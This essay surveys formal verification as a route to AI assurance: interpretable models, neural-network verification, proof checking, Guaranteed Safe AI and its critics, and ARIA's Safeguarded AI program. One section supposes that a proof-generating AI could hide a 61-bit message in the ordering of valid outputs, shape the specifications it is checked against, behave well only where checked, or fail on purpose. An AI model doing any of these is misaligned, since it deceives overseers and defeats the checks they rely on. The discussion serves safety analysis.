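Teams choose to verify software that suits verification. Cryptographic functions are short, change slowly, and have public standards that specify exactly what the result must be. Compression formats also have published descriptions. De Moura acknowledges in *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?* that zlib does one thing at a time and has a clean specification, unlike a database or a distributed system. Success with such components does not show that a payroll system would be as easy to verify.

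Research on automatic provers has the same bias. Ganguly and colleagues generated test programs in Rust, but their pipeline can't handle hash tables or information kept from one call to the next, both of which ordinary business software uses constantly.

Selection also affects the record of bugs, since a component with a precise standard and a careful team would probably have had fewer bugs than average even without a proof. Antithesis' *finding bugs in raft implementations* describes a related problem with Raft, the protocol that Verdi implements. Raft's formal specification covers only the core of the protocol, and the programs people run contain bugs in the rest. Antithesis sells testing, so it has an interest in saying this, but Fonseca and colleagues had found much the same.

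Supporters of verification reply that a few small components account for much of the risk. If seL4 fails to keep programs apart, every program on the machine is exposed. The Heartbleed bug in OpenSSL, a cryptographic library, went unnoticed through two years of code review and exposed the private communications of millions of people. In Rust, programmers can switch off the compiler's memory checks in blocks marked "unsafe", and according to Lean, this code accounts for about two thirds of the vulnerabilities in Rust software. Proofs that eliminated 90% of those would reduce the total by about 60%, even if the rest of the code remained unverified. Google engineers are building a tool to verify unsafe code.

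This is a good reply for security, but a weaker one for mistakes in what a program is supposed to do. If an administrator writes the wrong access policy, Cedar can enforce it correctly and still let the wrong person see a hospital's records. Similarly, a proof of the payroll system's encryption does not ensure that employees receive the right salary.

The reply also relies on teams choosing which components to verify by risk, but the selection problem is that they tend to choose by convenience. In cryptography, both criteria often lead to the same components, but in lean-zip they did not. The proofs covered the compression algorithm, which had a clear specification, but not the archive parser, which handles untrusted files and is the first code an attacker reaches.

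## Arguments over whether checked outputs can replace an interpretable model

To get assurance about a neural network's work, users can replace the network with a model simple enough to follow, prove something about the network itself, or leave it opaque and prove something about each output.

| | What it guarantees | What people have to specify | How it scales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretable model | A person can see how the model reaches a result, which may still be wrong | The form of the model, such as a short list of rules | Well for tables of meaningful data, less easily for images |
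| Proof about the network | A property holds for every input in some range | The range and the property | Cost can grow exponentially with the size of the network |
| Proof about each output | This output meets its specification | The specification | Cost depends on the output and its proof, not on the size of the network |

### A model that people can follow

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) describes an interpretable model as one whose form is usually restricted so that it is useful to someone or consistent with what people know about the subject. Her main example concerns COMPAS, a commercial system that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. COMPAS needs more than 130 factors, but Rudin reports that three rules using only age and the number of past crimes predict equally well.

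A judge who reads the three rules can see that they ignore the seriousness of the current charge, and can allow for that. COMPAS ignores it too, but Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. A longer form is also more likely to contain typing errors. If people enter each factor wrongly 1% of the time, about 73% of forms with 130 factors will contain at least one mistake.

Many developers instead keep an opaque model and build a second model to explain it. Rudin objects that nobody would need the original model if the explanation always matched it, and that users can't tell when to believe an explanation that sometimes doesn't match. Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that a network relied on, but do not show what the network did with them. In one of Rudin's examples, the map for the label "Siberian husky" looks essentially the same as the map for "transverse flute".

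Rudin calls it a myth that interpretable models must be less accurate. When she helped to predict failures in New York's power grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed set of data. Being able to interpret the results helped more, because it led the team to correct the data. This is good evidence for her claim when the data are tables of ages, charges or inspection records, but writing a proof is a different kind of task. In olympiad geometry, a conventional program with no neural network outscored AlphaGeometry, but no interpretable program is known to prove general theorems in Lean as well as neural generators do.

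An interpretable model can still make wrong predictions. The three rules are wrong about as often as COMPAS. Their advantage is that a reader may notice a problem that nobody thought to specify, such as a missing factor.

### A proof about the network itself

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports on an annual contest between tools that prove properties of neural networks. In a typical task, a tool receives a network that recognizes handwritten digits and an image of, say, a 7. It must prove that the network still classifies the image as a 7 when every pixel changes by up to some small amount, or find a changed image that the network classifies differently. A tool earns ten points for a correct result and loses 150 for an incorrect one.

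The tools can't try every changed image, so they calculate bounds on the network's output. Suppose a tiny network has two units, which compute max(0, x) and max(0, −x), and its output is their sum. We want to prove that the output never exceeds 1.5 when x is between −1 and 1. Each unit can reach 1, so adding the two maximums gives a bound of 2, which is too loose to prove this. The contest's winner, α,β-CROWN, uses *linear bounds*, which limit each unit by a linear function of the input. The first unit is at most (x + 1)/2 and the second at most (1 − x)/2. These bounds add up to 1, which proves the property for every x in the range.

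If linear bounds are still too loose, the tool splits the problem into cases, such as x above and below zero, and bounds each case separately. Each split can double the number of cases, so splitting on 100 units could produce about 10^30 of them. Good tools avoid most of this work, but Ladner and colleagues still call neural-network verification an open problem. The winning tool can process transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, but that doesn't mean it could prove anything useful about one with hundreds of billions of parameters.

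The contest's new specification language also lets people compare several runs of one network, so they can ask for a proof that raising a certain input never lowers the output. Rudin mentions this property as one way to make a model partly interpretable. With such a proof, people could rely on the property even in a network they can't understand.

A proof about a network can still leave out rounding errors and whether the network's answers are correct. Most of the methods reason about exact numbers, but computers round, so a borderline result can depend on the software that runs the network. A proof that an image classifier's answer stays the same when the pixels change also doesn't show that the answer is correct, because a network that answers "7" for every image meets that condition. Proving correctness would require a formal definition of what a 7 looks like.

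For a proof generator, the natural property to prove is that every proof the network writes is valid, but no current generator has this property. Checking each output separately works even if the generator fails 49 times out of 50.

### The case for checking only the outputs

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue in *Provably safe systems* that people don't need to understand the generator. They would require even an inscrutable AI system to prove that its recommended actions are safe. A checker can validate these proofs whatever the system's aims are, because no system, however intelligent, can prove a falsehood.

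On this view, a user can choose the most capable generator available and switch when a better one appears, without studying either. Referees similarly check a mathematician's proof without examining the author's brain. A user who insists on an interpretable generator has to wait until somebody builds one that is equally capable. Understanding might also provide less assurance than checking. Suppose researchers understood a generator well enough to show that 99.9% of its programs were correct. Out of a million programs, 1,000 would still be faulty, and nobody would know which ones.

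Tegmark and Omohundro still want interpretability. They expect that deployed systems will generally not be neural networks, whose inner workings seem too messy to verify. Instead, networks would discover algorithms, and AI systems would then turn those algorithms into ordinary code with a proof. As an exercise, they suggest training a network on unsorted lists and their sorted versions, then extracting the sorting algorithm it has found. They expect no loss of performance, because they think the strength of neural networks lies in learning algorithms rather than running them. This is plausible for sorting but remains a conjecture for recognizing a face.

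The argument for checking only outputs also assumes that people can state the property they want, have the resources to check the output for it, and can do so before they use the output.

### A sorting routine, a medical scan and a live server

A sorting routine meets all three conditions. The specification is short, since it only requires the result to be in order and contain the same elements as the input. A generator can prove the routine correct before anybody runs it, and one proof covers every list. If a neural network sorted the lists directly, checking each result would also take little computation. Testing the order of 1,000 numbers takes 999 comparisons.

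Suppose a network examines a chest scan and reports a tumor. Nobody can write a formula about pixels that is true exactly when the patient has a tumor. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) includes medical diagnosis among its examples, but the specification it gives, to diagnose diseases precisely and recommend effective treatment, is a goal in ordinary language that a checker couldn't apply. Doctors also can't check the answer before they use it, because confirming it may take a biopsy or months of observation.

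Certificates can still cover parts of the work, for example that the software calculated the size of a marked region correctly or that a suggested dose is below a limit. The diagnosis needs other evidence, such as trials on patients whose condition is known. Interpretability could also help with diagnosis. If the network had learned to rely on a label printed on the scan, a doctor who could follow its reasoning might notice. Rudin concedes that interpretability is much harder to define for images, but she thinks designers can build in some forms of it without losing accuracy.

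An agent that frees disk space on a company's server is an intermediate case. Its specification might allow it to delete only files that are more than 90 days old and have a backup. This rule is easy to state and takes little computation to check. But another program may change a file or remove its backup between the check and the deletion, so the server has to lock both until the agent has finished.

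A series of permitted actions can also do harm that no single action would. If an agent may transfer up to $100 at a time, 1,000 valid certificates let it transfer $100,000, unless the specification also limits the total. No formula can express the instruction to delete nothing that anybody will need, because that depends on what people decide to do next. Checking can rule out the kinds of damage people described in advance. For everything else, the company still has to limit the agent's access and watch what it does.

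### Guaranteed Safe AI and its critics

Dalrymple and colleagues want to extend formal guarantees to AI systems that act in the physical world. They keep the specification and the checker, which they call a verifier, and add a *world model*, a mathematical description of how the AI system affects its surroundings. The verifier has to show that the system meets its safety specification in that model. It can give a proof, an upper limit on the probability of harm, or an estimate of that limit that improves with more computing. The AI system can remain uninterpretable, but people should ideally be able to understand the world model.

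A simple controller shows how much depends on that description. Suppose a room is 4 degrees too warm, and a controller always applies a correction of 1.5 times the error. In a model where the heating and cooling equipment delivers exactly the requested correction, the errors are 4, −2, 1 and −0.5 degrees. A one-line proof shows that the error halves in size at every step. If the real equipment is twice as strong as the model assumes, each correction is three times the error, and the errors are 4, −8, 16 and −32 degrees. The proof is still valid for the model, but it does not apply to the real equipment.

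Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a guarantee can take such uncertainty into account. If the model's chance of being wrong at each step is at most ε, a guarantee over n steps should hold with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For 1,000 steps, that is 99.9% if ε is one in a million, but only 37% if it is one in a thousand. The value of ε can't be derived by logic, so somebody has to estimate it from observations.

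People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest allowing for everything a person might do instead of predicting what they will do. For example, a car's world model could assume that a pedestrian may move in any direction at up to 3 meters per second. The pedestrian could then be anywhere within 6 meters after two seconds and within 30 meters after ten. A car that has to be safe in every case might never get down a busy street. Allowing for more behavior makes the guarantee more reliable but the system less useful.

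Tegmark and Omohundro make a more ambitious proposal, in which computer chips would run software only if it came with a proof, and DNA synthesizers and drones would also need one to operate. They argue that nothing less would be safe, and appeal to Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement that is true in all models has a proof. They reason that because computers have finitely many states, a safety property without a proof must have a violation, which a powerful AI system may find. This is sound for an exact mathematical description of a machine, but the theorem does not cover anything the description omits. A proof may also exist without anybody being able to find it, and checking every state one by one is impractical because even 300 bits of memory have more possible states than the observable universe has atoms.

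#### Dickson's objections

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson responds to both proposals by arguing that proofs apply to symbols and not to the world. Engineers verified the software of the Mars lander Perseverance against bugs, but they did not verify the landing itself. He cites an analysis in which software accounts for about 20% of the risk in Mars missions, so perfect software would leave the other 80%.

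Living things are harder to model than landers. Dickson argues that proving a virus with a given DNA sequence is harmless would require simulating years of its effects on a human body. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. A simulation also needs measurements to start from. Researchers at Google worked for years to map a millionth of a human brain, and the map took up 1.4 petabytes.

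Even with a perfect proof, the owner of a DNA synthesizer would have to check whether the physical machine matches the one the proof describes. A hidden circuit or a manufacturing defect could make the proof irrelevant. Chatbot users have even less evidence, because they can't inspect the computer that runs the chatbot.

Dickson expected AI to help with proving theorems, but he thought major help with modeling and measurement would come only with superintelligence, and therefore too late. The large formal proofs of 2026 don't refute this view, because none of them required a model of the physical world.

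#### The replies

One reader replied that Dickson had attacked a more ambitious claim about DNA than Dalrymple and colleagues made. Their paper mentions synthesizers that provably can't make *certain* pathogens. A machine could check each order against a list of forbidden sequences without simulating a body. The guarantee would be real, but it would not cover a dangerous sequence missing from the list. Dickson also writes as if supporters mostly want a failure rate of zero, whereas Dalrymple and colleagues explicitly accept limits on the probability of failure.

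Dalrymple and colleagues had already replied to the general objection that the world is too complex to model. They argue that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes those assumptions explicit. This is a fair point, because people can test or dispute an explicit assumption, although it may be just as false as a hidden one.

They also argue, less convincingly, that if AI systems become dangerous because they can reliably carry out complicated plans, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. But an attacker needs only one plan that works and may get many tries, whereas a guarantee has to cover every plan. The attacker's knowledge of the world might also be stored in a network that nobody can audit.

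Zac Hatfield-Dodds's talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* welcomes the use of AI to develop verified software but denies that this can substitute for work on AI safety. It argues that if people built only verified tools instead of generally capable AI, those tools could not compete. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by Nora Ammann, a co-author of the Guaranteed Safe AI proposal, answers Hatfield-Dodds and Dickson. A reader of the post asked what share of economically valuable work consists of tasks whose results people can formally verify. Hatfield-Dodds's objection largely depends on that share, since verified tools would be uncompetitive only if the results of much valuable work could not be formally verified. Critics and supporters come closest in another exchange under the post, in which one commenter dismissed the idea of specifying and verifying nontrivial safety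 properties, and the other agreed with much of the criticism but defended the plan to improve software security.

#### The UK's Safeguarded AI program

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder, has run a program since 2024 to put these ideas into practice. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the program has £59 million. Its original aim was to show that AI could control physical systems, such as energy grids, under mathematical guarantees.

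The plan has changed twice. Dalrymple, the program's first director, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he had stopped selecting a team to develop specialized AI for the program. Frontier models were improving so fast that he expected them to acquire many of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA later canceled the next round of funding for physical applications and turned mainly to cybersecurity. Ammann, who now directs the program, adds in its revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that a timely international agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind verified "gatekeepers" had become less likely.

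ARIA's stated reason for leaving physical applications was the speed of AI progress, not a failure to model the world, so its decision does not confirm Dickson's objections. But the program hasn't refuted them either. ARIA's most prominently featured physical project concerns medicine supply chains. Its team has interviewed more than 80 professionals, built mathematical models and identified promising applications, but this preparatory work does not yet show how well a verified AI system would run a supply chain.

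Dalrymple's leading candidate for a demonstration was a verified firewall to protect connections between sites such as power stations and waterworks. A firewall's specification is about data, so it is much easier to state than a specification of safety for a patient or a pedestrian. In September 2026, ARIA opened another call for proposals, with decisions due at the end of November.

### What a valid certificate leaves open

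Even a correct specification usually permits many outputs, and the generator chooses among them. Suppose a company asks for its customer records sorted by surname, and 20 customers are named Smith. The Smiths can be listed in about 2.4 × 10^18 orders, all of which meet the specification. A generator could always put a favored customer first. It could also hide a 61-bit message in the order, enough for a short password, and the certificate would be just as valid.

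The company can remove this freedom by requiring the Smiths to stay in their original order, which leaves only one correct result, or by having a trusted program shuffle them. Either remedy works only if somebody realizes the order matters. Programs have more places to hide a choice. Two routines that always return the same answers may take different amounts of time, and an attacker might learn part of a secret key by measuring the difference. This freedom is mostly harmless for a mathematical theorem, because any valid proof will do.

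Ammann observes that as verification expands, trust concentrates in the specifications and the assumptions around them. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI systems could propose and criticize specifications. If the same system also writes the output, it can influence which outputs the checker permits and then choose among them. Ammann therefore wants tools that show reviewers the edge cases and hidden assumptions in a specification before they approve it.

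A certificate is also poor evidence about a generator's aims. A generator might prove 1,000 programs correct because it reliably does what its users want, or because the checker would have rejected anything else. If the second explanation is right, the same model might not do what users want when it answers an email or edits a file without a check. A generator might also fail on purpose. If it returns nothing for a problem, users can't tell whether the problem was too hard or the generator withheld a solution.

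Dalrymple and colleagues hoped to limit this danger by training a specialized prover only on mathematics and computer science and letting it interact only with a theorem prover. It would have little information about the outside world and little ability to affect it. But many of the best results in 2026 came from general models such as Claude, which people also use for many tasks without a checker. Users can still isolate such a model while it writes proofs, but that doesn't remove the information it learned in training. Predicting how the model will behave elsewhere requires evidence about the model itself, from tests, monitoring or some way of following its reasoning.

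### The value of understanding

Rudin distinguishes understanding how a model works from understanding how the world works. A readable proof can provide the second kind by showing why a theorem is true, even if nobody knows how the generator found it. A formal certificate may provide neither. The 2016 computer-generated proof of the Boolean Pythagorean triples theorem, for example, takes up about 200 terabytes, which is too long for anyone to read.

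Hales writes that he values mathematics for its consistency and its unparalleled reliability in support of science and civilization. An engineer who uses a theorem to design a bridge needs it to be true, and gains little from knowing why. To reassure mathematicians who distrust Lean's unfamiliar logic, Hales cites a 1997 result by Benjamin Werner, who showed how to translate ordinary set theory into a logic of this kind, and a version of that logic into set theory with some additional axioms.

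In *Human skepticism and formal verification*, Benjamin Friedman (2026) says he believes theorems that Lean has verified, but calls this "basically an appeal to authority". He will not say that he *knows* OpenAI's results are true until he has studied them and convinced himself. He treats doubt as a way of learning, and borrows an example from the mathematician David Bessis, who claims that a straight line can't meet a circle in more than two points. Readers who try to imagine a third point will fail, and in doing so they will see why the claim is true.

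Friedman also describes explaining a research problem to a famous mathematician, who saw within one conversation which assumptions it would need. Friedman and his advisor had taken months to reach the same conclusion. Friedman attributes the difference to the mathematician's many years of forming and testing mental pictures, which accepting a certificate does not replace.

Mathematicians often cite theorems without reading the proofs, relying on a referee's review that they can't repeat. They can rerun a formal proof in Lean, and use a different checker if they distrust the first, so calling it an appeal to authority is a little unfair. But repeating the check would not give Friedman the mental picture he is looking for.

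The disagreement predates Lean. In 1994, the geometer and Fields Medalist William Thurston wrote the best-known defense of understanding. According to *W. P. Thurston and French mathematics* (2019), he insisted that mathematics consists of ways of seeing and thinking, not definitions, theorems and proofs. He later wrote that it exists only in "a living community of mathematicians that spreads understanding".

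*Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out that people often quote Thurston without the context. Thurston wrote *On proof and progress in mathematics* in reply to Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn, who had warned against speculative mathematics and used his work as an example. He had announced a major theorem about three-dimensional spaces but never published the full proof. He was defending mathematicians who share ideas before writing out every detail, and did not have machine-written proofs in mind.

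In *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, Jaffe and Quinn praised Thurston's account of how people learn mathematics, but thought it missed the need for a reliable written record. They discuss his example, Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which experts believed because of its main ideas long before anyone could check the details. The version Wiles announced in 1993 had a serious gap, so Lean would have rejected it. Wiles was able to close the gap the following year, with help from his former student Richard Taylor, because he understood the argument well enough to find another approach.
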